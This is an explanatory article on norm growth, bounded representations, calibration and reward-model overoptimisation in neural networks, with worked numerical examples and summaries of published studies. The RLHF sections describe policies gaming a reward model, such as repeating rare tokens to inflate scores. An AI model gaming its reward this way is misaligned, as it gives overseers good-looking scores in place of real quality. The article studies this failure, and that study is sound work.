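# Bounded representations as a safeguard against runaway optimisation in neural networks

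## What is a bounded representation, and what can run away in training?

A bounded representation is a list of numbers inside a neural network, with a rule that keeps the numbers from exceeding a fixed size. Neural networks do all their work on lists of numbers. A language model, for example, turns each piece of text into a long list, alters it layer by layer, and converts the last version into a prediction. Training tends to make many of these numbers larger. Engineers cap them mostly to stop training from breaking down, but some researchers hope that caps might also make a network less prone to unjustified certainty, and less prone to driving up a score long after the score has stopped measuring anything useful. Whether caps do this depends on which numbers are capped and on what might run away.

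### The parts of a network

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting vector is the hidden state, or representation, of the input at that layer. A vector's norm is its length, here the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Weights also have a norm, computed the same way over all their entries. After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens (words or fragments of words) that could come next.

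Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer, and training adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers this loss. For three answers with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the top answer gets a probability of 0.665. Multiplying all three logits by five raises that probability to 0.993, although the ranking is the same and the network has no new evidence. This lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.007 if the top answer is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 5.01 if the second answer is correct.

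Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so (102, 101, 100) also gives 0.665. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Bounding the logits above and below still caps confidence, because it limits those gaps. With three answers and every logit between −1 and 1, the top probability cannot exceed 0.787.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. This running sum can grow with depth, so designers insert normalisation layers, which rescale each hidden state to a standard size. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, break the older version, LayerNorm, into three steps: subtracting the mean, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1); rescaling the result to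 length 1; and multiplying by √d, where d is the number of entries. A learned scale and shift usually follow. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, describe RMSNorm as the de facto standard.

A normalisation layer's position matters as much as its formula. In the common "Pre-LN" arrangement, it acts on the copy of the hidden state that enters each layer and leaves the running sum, called the residual stream, unbounded. Zhang and colleagues link this to very large activations that accumulate from layer to layer.

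### Reward models and human feedback

Training a model to predict text is not enough to make it a good assistant, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to close part of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The language model in this last step is called the policy.

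A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the head, that turns the final hidden state into a single number. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The scores have no upper or lower limit. A margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.731 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993, so training can improve its fit to a pair that the model already ranks correctly just by scaling up the scores. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the score into three factors, r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ, where w is the vector of weights in the head, h is the final hidden state and ψ is the angle between them. A positive score can grow if either vector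 gets longer or the angle between them shrinks.

Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, the last step of RLHF usually carries a restraint. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which the policy π maximises:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. It penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outputs, and it is zero when P and Q agree. If the reference model gives two responses 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by the coefficient β. Lambert notes that it is largest where the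 policy gives high probability to something the reference model gave low probability. The penalty applies only to outputs and does not limit the numbers inside the network.

### Five things that can have a bound

People use "bounded" for limits on quite different quantities. Five matter here, with c for the limit:

| Quantity | The bound | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | norm of the weights at most c | hidden states, through many layers or large inputs |
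| Hidden state | norm of the vector at most c | logits, if the output weights grow |
| Logits | every raw score between −c and c | weights and hidden states further back |
| Reward | every score between −c and c | weights, hidden states and logits of the policy |
| Sensitivity to input | a change of size s in the input changes the output by at most L · s | the output itself, as the input grows |

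The number L in the last row is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change in its input. Unlike the other rows' bounds, it limits how much the output can change, not how large it can be. For example, f(x) = x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its output can grow without limit. The output of sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, even though the function magnifies small changes near zero a thousandfold.

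The other bounds are only loosely related, as a toy network shows. If the hidden state is fixed at (1, 0), with norm 1, and the output weights for two answers are (50, 0) and (−50, 0), the logits are 50 and −50. The network is practically certain of the first answer, even though its hidden state is small. Limits on weights also limit hidden states, but often too loosely to be useful. For example, 36 plain layers, each able to double the length of a vector, can together lengthen it about 69 billion times.

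Normalisation layers are the most important case in practice. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that the core of LayerNorm gives the same output when its input is multiplied by any positive factor. The hidden states (0.01, −0.01) and (300, −300) both become (1, −1), if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. So the vector entering each layer has a fixed length, while the vector in the residual stream can have any length. The same operation can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Flipping the signs of (0.01, −0.01) moves the input by less than 0.03 but moves the output from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), a distance of 2.83, so the operation has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 even though its output is bounded.

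### Imposing a bound

Designers can build a bound into the architecture so that no setting of the weights breaks it. GeoNorm, a design that Zhang and colleagues extend, keeps every hidden state at constant norm by rotating the vector instead of adding to it. In one of their own variants, the network removes the part of a layer's output that points along the current hidden state, adds the rest to that state, and rescales the sum to the state's previous length. For example, adding a remaining update of (0, 4) to a hidden state of (3, 0) gives (3, 4), with length 5, which the network rescales to (1.8, 2.4), with length 3. Other designs replace the normalisation layer with a function such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

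A penalty discourages large values but doesn't set a hard limit on them. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write the general form of a training problem as an experience term, which measures how well the model does, plus λ times a regularisation term. In the familiar L2 penalty, the regularisation term is the sum of squared weights. This discourages large weights, but training can still produce them if they improve the experience term enough. A penalty may also act on something other than the quantity it is meant to restrain. Hong and colleagues penalise the square of the average reward score in each batch of training examples, to rein in extreme scores and the hidden states behind them. Two scores of 1,000 and −1,000 average to zero and incur no penalty, so any effect this method has on extreme scores comes through the course of training and not from a hard limit.

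Clipping and projection limit values after the network or the optimiser has produced them. Clipping replaces any value above the limit with the limit. Projection moves a vector to the nearest permitted point. With a maximum norm of 1, projection turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), which keeps its direction, while clipping each entry at 1 gives (1, 1), which changes it. Clipping can also erase a ranking, because under a ceiling of 1, rewards of 5 and 9 both become 1 and training no longer reinforces the better response more strongly. Projection is also a bound by construction when it is applied inside every layer.

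### What can run away

A quantity runs away in training when it keeps rising after it has stopped tracking the goal it was meant to serve. Growth alone is harmless and is often part of learning. The norms of weights or hidden states can run away, and the immediate danger is that training can become unstable. Confidence can also run away, with probabilities climbing towards 1 while accuracy stays the same. In a reward model, the same drift appears in the margins. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure, and adds a penalty so that the loss is lowest at a finite margin.

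Value estimates run away through a different mechanism. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the total future reward from a situation and correct each estimate partly using the estimate for the next situation, so errors can compound. Suppose a single weight v gives one situation the value v and the next situation the value 2v, every reward is zero, and the method discounts the future by a factor of 0.9. The true values are zero, but the target for the first situation is 1.8v, so a learning step that closes a tenth of the gap between v and the target multiplies v by 1.08. If training keeps updating the first situation without updating the second, a weight that starts at 1 exceeds 2,000 after a hundred steps.

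The last candidate is the proxy reward, the score that training maximises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) open *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, which matches human judgement fairly well on ordinary responses but less well on the strange ones that strong optimisation produces.

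To study this, Gao and colleagues compared the proxy with a gold reward, a better measure that in their experiments came from a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Overoptimisation means continuing to raise the proxy after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall, and the gold reward did eventually fall. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation the policy does get better at what the reward model scores, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. For instance, a policy may repeat rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training. Wang and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the search itself, which pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

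The literature uses "over-optimization" inconsistently. Hong and colleagues apply it to a reward model whose accuracy rises on familiar prompts and responses but stalls or drops on unfamiliar ones. That failure can arise before a policy is trained against the reward model, and it is closer to what Lambert calls overfitting. Fixing it may or may not help prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

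### From large norms to exploited rewards

The argument for bounds as a safeguard is that these failures form a causal chain, in which training increases norms, larger norms produce extreme scores, and an optimiser exploits those scores even though they are misleading. Hong and colleagues argue for most of this chain in reward models. They argue that training widens the spread of hidden-state norms, that scores grow with those norms, and that the reward model becomes overconfident and generalises badly. If the whole chain holds, limiting the norm should reduce the exploitation.

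Each link could fail separately. A norm may grow in a place where the next normalisation layer removes its effect, and then no score becomes more extreme. An extreme score may mislead about certainty without misleading about the choice, as in the softmax example, where the top answer stayed on top. The link to exploitation is the least obvious, because multiplying every reward by five does not change which response scores highest. With a KL penalty, though, the scale has a definite effect:

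5 · (average reward) − β · KL = 5 · [average reward − (β/5) · KL]

Multiplying the rewards by five has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a fifth, so inflated scores let the policy move further from the reference model unless someone raises β to match. Large scores can therefore lead to exploitation, but a reward model with small scores still directs the optimiser to a bad response if it ranks that response above a good one. Maier and colleagues argue that optimisation itself should be limited because nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down. A cap on internal numbers does not set such a limit.

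## Why do norms grow during training?

A network's weight norm grows during training for two reasons. First, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits get larger, so training keeps enlarging them even after every answer is right. Second, training steps tend to be nearly perpendicular to the existing weights, and adding a perpendicular step to a vector always makes it longer. Developers counter both effects with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The final norm depends on where this shrinkage balances the growth.

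### A loss with no minimum

The simplest case is a network with one weight w and one training example, where the network gives the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−w)), which always falls as w rises, so no finite w minimises it.

Gradient descent moves w downhill in small steps. In the limit of very small steps, this becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow, whose speed equals the steepness of the loss:

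dw/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(w))

Collecting the terms in w on one side and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

exp(w) + w = t + 1

At t = 1,000 the weight is about 6.9 and the probability is 0.999. At t = 1,000,000 the weight is about 13.8. The weight never stops growing, but its growth slows because each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3.

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss stops the weight growing once λw = 1/(1 + exp(w)). For λ = 0.01, this happens near w = 3.36, which gives a probability of 0.966. Reducing λ to 0.001 lets the weight reach about 5.2, which gives a probability of 0.995.

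Contradictory data can also stop the growth, even without a penalty. If the example has the wrong label one time in ten, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9, where w is about 2.2. Unlimited growth therefore requires training data that the network can fit perfectly. The same is true of reward models, whose loss has this form with the margin r₁ − r₂ in place of w.

### From one weight to many

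Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear classifiers, which multiply the input by a vector of weights and answer yes or no according to the sign of the result. Their theorem needs linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. It also needs a smooth loss that falls towards zero exponentially, as the logistic loss above does, and steps that are small enough for the data. From any starting point, the weights then follow

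w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It points in the maximum-margin direction, whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The norm of the weights therefore grows without limit, while their direction converges to that of ŵ.

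The weights settle in the maximum-margin direction because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 148 times as much as one with a score of 15. Once the weights are large, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient, so the weights turn to move the boundary away from them. They turn slowly, with the remaining error in direction typically shrinking like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the training loss falls like 1/t.

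The small-step condition is not essential for logistic regression. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves the same logarithmic growth for constant steps in the "edge of stability" regime, where the steps are too large for the loss to fall steadily. The choice of optimiser matters more for the direction of the weights. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reached zero training error but settled on a different direction from gradient descent. Any method that drives this loss to zero on separable data still has to lengthen the weights without limit, since no finite weights give zero loss.

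A different loss removes the incentive to increase the norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts separable classification with linear regression under squared error, where finite weights can fit the data exactly. Overshooting a target raises this loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount, so larger outputs stop reducing the loss once they reach their targets.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are homogeneous if they add no constants (biases) between layers, and L is then the number of layers. The theorem assumes an exponential-type loss and that training at some point gets the loss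 low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, not steps of finite size.

Under these conditions, the weight norm grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L). The normalised margin, the smallest score on any training example divided by the Lth power of the norm, tends to increase. The direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not give the largest possible margin.

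Because of the exponent 1/L, monitoring the weight norm of a deep network can miss a large rise in its logits. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, log t doubles. The weight norm of a one-layer model roughly doubles too, while that of a ten-layer model rises by only about 7%. The logits roughly double in both models, because the ten-layer network's output scales with the tenth power of its weights.

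### Growth alongside better accuracy

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without any penalty on the weights. They tracked the norm of the last layer's weights, and measured error and loss on validation images that they had kept out of training:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Norm | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
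|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm doubled while the classifier made fewer mistakes. The validation loss also more than doubled, because larger logits increase the loss on each remaining mistake. This reflects worse calibration. Most of the gain in accuracy came early. After epoch 400, the norm rose by more than a third, but the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

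In theory, good performance on new examples comes from the direction of the weights, not their length. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number changes none of its decisions, but turning them towards a larger margin does change its decisions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses standard results on margins to explain why large-margin classifiers generalise well. Lyu and Li found a related benefit in image classifiers. After longer training, an image had to be changed noticeably more to alter the network's answer, for both test and training images.

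A rising norm is weak evidence of a problem. Stopping the rise may also do some harm, since a penalty of fixed strength generally leads to a direction other than the maximum-margin one. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that this difference disappears as the penalty approaches zero, so a weak penalty should do little harm.

### Scaling up without learning

Growth can also take the place of useful learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied this through grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new examples only much later, often suddenly. Their main task was addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 on reaching 113. They trained small networks on 40% of the possible pairs, usually without weight decay, and tested them on the rest.

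Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned with a direction that Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimisation. Moving in this direction multiplies all the logits by a constant greater than 1, which lowers the loss without changing any predictions. In a homogeneous network, it is the direction of the current weights, so moving along it increases their norm. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means exact alignment.

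The process ends in rounding error. Computers commonly store these numbers in a 32-bit format (float32) that keeps 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1. With one competing answer, a logit gap above about 16 makes the competitor's term in the softmax sum too small to change the total. The computer then calculates a probability of exactly 1, a loss of exactly 0 and no gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The one-weight network above would reach this point at a training time of about 8.4 million.

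In their runs on modular addition, accuracy on the test pairs stopped improving when collapse began. The more precise the arithmetic in the softmax, the later this happened. Setting the correct answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient is the cause.

Two remedies separate the effects of norm growth. The first, StableMax, replaces softmax's exponential with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x, so it grows only linearly. For logits of 10 and 0, softmax gives the top answer a probability of 0.99995, while StableMax gives it 0.917. With this change alone, the networks grokked without weight decay even though their weight norms increased substantially, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation on these tasks.

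The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. ⊥Grad prevents only the growth that merely scales the logits, so the norm can still increase, because steps perpendicular to the weights lengthen the vector. Weight decay pulls the weights back along their own direction, and Prieto and colleagues say this is why it reliably produces grokking. The delay remains under weight decay because scaling up the weights at first reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty, and growth continues until this reverses.

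These experiments used tiny networks on tasks with exact answers, where overfitting is easy. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied the same rounding error in image classifiers and found that it can itself make norms grow rapidly. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits for one example add up to zero, so the push that raises the correct answer's logit balances the pushes that lower the others. Softmax collapse rounds the first push to zero and leaves the others. The average of the output weights then drifts away from the average hidden state, the hidden states drift the opposite way, and each movement strengthens the other. Both averages grow exponentially, far faster than the logarithmic rate in the theorems.

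This growth ended in loss spikes when training used the whole dataset at every step. Liu and colleagues saw spikes in all 20 runs with four image architectures, but not in a fifth, ResNet18, which appears to learn fast enough to avoid them. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, as did forcing the gradients to sum to zero. The spikes also disappeared with ordinary small batches, but hidden states and logits still grew rapidly late in training.

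### Steps that lengthen the weights

Normalisation layers bring in the second mechanism. If a normalisation layer directly follows a layer's multiplication by its weights, doubling all those weights doubles the result and the normalisation cancels the change. Such weights are scale-invariant: for every positive r,

loss(r · w) = loss(w)

The loss doesn't change as r varies, so its slope along w is zero and the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step δ gives

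‖w + δ‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖δ‖²

When each update is perpendicular to the weight vector, the norm of the weights can only rise. If the norm starts at 1 and each step has length 0.1, every step adds 0.01 to the squared norm, so the norm reaches 2 after 300 steps and 10 after 9,900. This happens whether or not the loss rewards larger weights.

Increasing the norm of scale-invariant weights doesn't change the network's output, so it doesn't make answers more confident, but it does slow learning. A perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 2 by only 2.9 degrees. The gradient also shrinks in inverse proportion to the norm, which slows plain gradient descent further.

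Weight norms can grow even without exact scale invariance. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) analyses the case where random variation between batches of training data dominates the updates. These random steps have no preferred direction relative to the weights, so on average they are also perpendicular to the weights and increase their norm.

The weight matrix that produces the logits has no normalisation layer after it, so its norm affects the probabilities, and increasing it keeps lowering the loss. Liu and colleagues put a LayerNorm immediately before this matrix in one of their networks. The LayerNorm limited the hidden state, and training enlarged the output weights instead. Their norm ended up much larger than without the LayerNorm, and the loss spikes arrived sooner.

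### The balance with weight decay

Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of every weight at each step, so it removes more as the norm grows. In the example above, each step adds 0.01 to the squared norm regardless of its size, so at some norm the two effects cancel. If decay shrinks the weight vector by 0.1% at each step, it reduces the squared norm by about 0.2%, and the two balance when 0.002 · ‖w‖² = 0.01, at a norm of about 2.24.

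Kosson and colleagues derived the balance for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate shrinking step:

‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC / 2λ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and C is the number of weights in the vector. For 1,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.001, the norm settles near 2.2 when λ = 0.1 and near 7.1 when λ = 0.01. It takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps to settle, which is 5,000 in the first case and 50,000 in the second. The formula assumes purely random updates and scale-invariant weights, but Kosson and colleagues report that its predictions held well in the networks they trained. Where the loss also pushes weights outwards, as it does in the output layer, the norm should settle at a higher value.

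Weight decay keeps scale-invariant weights turning at a steady rate. It cannot help by keeping the network's function simple, because shrinking these weights does not change the function. At balance, the average angle they turn per step depends on the learning rate η, the weight decay coefficient λ and Adam's momentum setting, and no longer on the size of the gradients. Kosson and colleagues got the benefits of weight decay from optimisers that controlled this angle directly. For these weights, a limit on the norm sets the speed of learning and gives no reason to expect a more cautious network.

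### Norm growth in language models

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of norm growth in a practical language model, using 104 versions of the 220-million-weight T5-base saved during training. The norm of the weights in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones, and the direction of the weights stabilised.

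The norm of the weights would grow with the square root of the number of steps, t, if every step had the same length and was perpendicular to the current weights. Merrill and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine similarity between each step and the weights. It rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to near zero, so the steps were close to perpendicular. Their length was fairly steady, increasing only slightly. If the steps had lined up with the weights, T5's learning-rate schedule would have allowed growth as fast as exp(√t). The square-root growth also depends on that schedule, so a model trained with a different one could follow a different curve.

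Merrill and colleagues were mainly interested in where such growth leads. They define the saturated version of a network as the limit of its output as all its weights are multiplied by an ever larger constant:

sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

Here x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. Attention is the step in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions, weighted by a softmax. In the saturated version of a transformer, each position draws only on the position with the highest score, or on the average of the highest-scoring positions if several tie.

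To estimate how close real models come to saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied the weights by 1,000 and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after, averaged over 100 sentences. In the final layer the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, though RoBERTa reached 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT scored lower than the others. Every trained model was more saturated than a randomly initialised version, and the small transformers that Merrill and colleagues trained themselves reached 1.00.

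Saturated networks can compute less than unsaturated ones, so Merrill and colleagues suggest that norm growth steers training towards simpler functions. This may also explain why growth and good generalisation go together, but the researchers did not test whether saturation improves accuracy.

More recently, Liu and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 110 million weights on web text, using Adam and no weight decay. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 when it was computed in float64. More precise arithmetic made the growth worse, the reverse of what happened in the image classifiers. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to the uneven frequency of words, which pushes the output weights and hidden states in a shared direction even without rounding errors. Subtracting the average of the output weights stabilised the logits. Only the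 differences between logits affect the model's predictions, so a mean of 498 does not by itself make the model more certain.

In the same model, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in fixed phrases such as "example.org". For most of the text, the model had not reached the near-perfect fit that makes norms grow without limit in the theorems, so the theorems are a poor guide to pretraining on text. The theorems apply better where a network can get every training example right, as a large reward model may on a modest set of comparisons.

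It is less clear whether T5's square-root growth persists under current training methods, because T5 used an older optimiser, AdaFactor, and the GPT experiment measured logits and left out weight decay. Merrill and colleagues ran a small test with AdamW, for one pass through a small dataset. Strong decay prevented growth, but the common setting of 0.01 did not. The run was probably much too short for that setting to do so, since Kosson and colleagues' formula implies that the balance takes about 50,000 steps to approach at AdamW's usual learning rate of 0.001. In a long run with stronger decay, the norm should level off, then drift down as developers lower the learning rate towards the end.

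The same geometry gives a prediction for Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes each update to a table of weights so that it has about the same strength in every direction. This nearly fixes each update's length for a table of a given size. If the updates are also close to perpendicular to the weights, then at a constant learning rate norms should grow with the square root of the number of training steps, or level off if weight decay is used. Testing either prediction requires a record of weight norms over a full training run, which Merrill and colleagues encouraged developers to keep whenever they pretrain a new language model.

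## Does norm growth make a network overconfident?

Norm growth often seems to make image classifiers overconfident. Once a classifier gets nearly every training example right, further training keeps enlarging its logits, which makes it more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Dividing all the logits by a single constant corrects much of this overconfidence on inputs similar to the training data, but not on inputs far from it. Language models also become overconfident after preference training, but the evidence points more to the rewards used in that training than to norm growth.

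### Measuring overconfidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. If it is well calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

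ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.09, or 9%. This classifier is right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, so it is overconfident. The ECE alone doesn't show this, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A classifier that is right 72% of the time and gives every answer 72% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

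### Temperature scaling

A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way classification tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the other combinations of network and dataset they tried had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

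Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and that stronger weight decay improved calibration even after it began to reduce accuracy. Both findings fit an explanation based on norms. The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network to a standard size across each batch of examples, fits less well: it made a six-layer network's calibration worse while slightly improving its accuracy. Controlling the size of hidden values therefore does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

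Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T, the temperature. They chose T to minimise the cross-entropy loss on examples kept out of training. A temperature of 5 would undo the fivefold scaling in the first section's softmax example. The order of the logits stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

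Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class. The fitted factors were nearly equal, so the extra freedom gained almost nothing. Most of the error therefore came from logits that were too large by a common factor, which is what norm growth would produce. Norm growth may not have been the cause, though, because dividing the logits can also correct overconfidence that arose in another way. Dividing by a single factor remains standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective calibration method to apply after training.

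### Weight norms and calibration in the same training run

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150, and from then on both the test loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the increase came entirely from misclassified images, where the network was giving its wrong answers higher and higher probabilities.

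Mukhoti and colleagues attributed this partly to growing weights, and compared cross-entropy with a different loss, the focal loss:

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

Here p is the probability of the correct answer and γ is a constant the designer chooses. The factor in front shrinks the loss on examples where p is already high. With γ = 2, the gradient from an example at p = 0.9 is about 3% as large as under cross-entropy, so training pushes its probability towards 1 much less strongly.

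At first, the last layer's weights had a larger norm in the networks trained with focal loss than in the one trained with cross-entropy. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The focal-loss networks ended up better calibrated.

This suggests that norm growth is a cause of overconfidence, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that focal loss also directly favours more even probabilities, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Focal loss also only slows the growth. In the one-weight network of the previous section, the focal loss at large w falls like exp(−(1 + γ)w) instead of exp(−w). With γ = 2, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 0.77 to the weight instead of 2.3.

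Stopping training early to improve calibration can reduce accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the cross-entropy network from the epoch with the best validation ECE, its calibration on test images improved, but it made significantly more mistakes. Accuracy was still improving while calibration got worse, as in the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues.

### Training on direction alone

A more direct test is to stop training from gaining anything by lengthening the logits. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, did this with a loss they call LogitNorm. During training, it divides the vector of logits z by its own norm and by a constant τ before the softmax:

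loss = −ln softmax(z / (τ‖z‖)), taken at the correct answer

Doubling z leaves this loss unchanged, so training can reduce it only by changing the direction of z.

Wei and colleagues trained a 40-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its confidence exposed unfamiliar images, taken from six other collections. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. They also tried ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm of the logits. In the results below, the unfamiliar images behind the last column are house numbers from a dataset called SVHN:

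| Training loss | Unfamiliar images that pass | Logit norm, CIFAR-10 | Logit norm, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.5% | 12.80 | 10.91 |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 57.6% | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| LogitNorm | 15.7% | 1.48 | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by about two thirds, while accuracy hardly changed (94.69%, compared with 94.75% without it). On CIFAR-100, the share fell less, from 79.8% to 58.5%.

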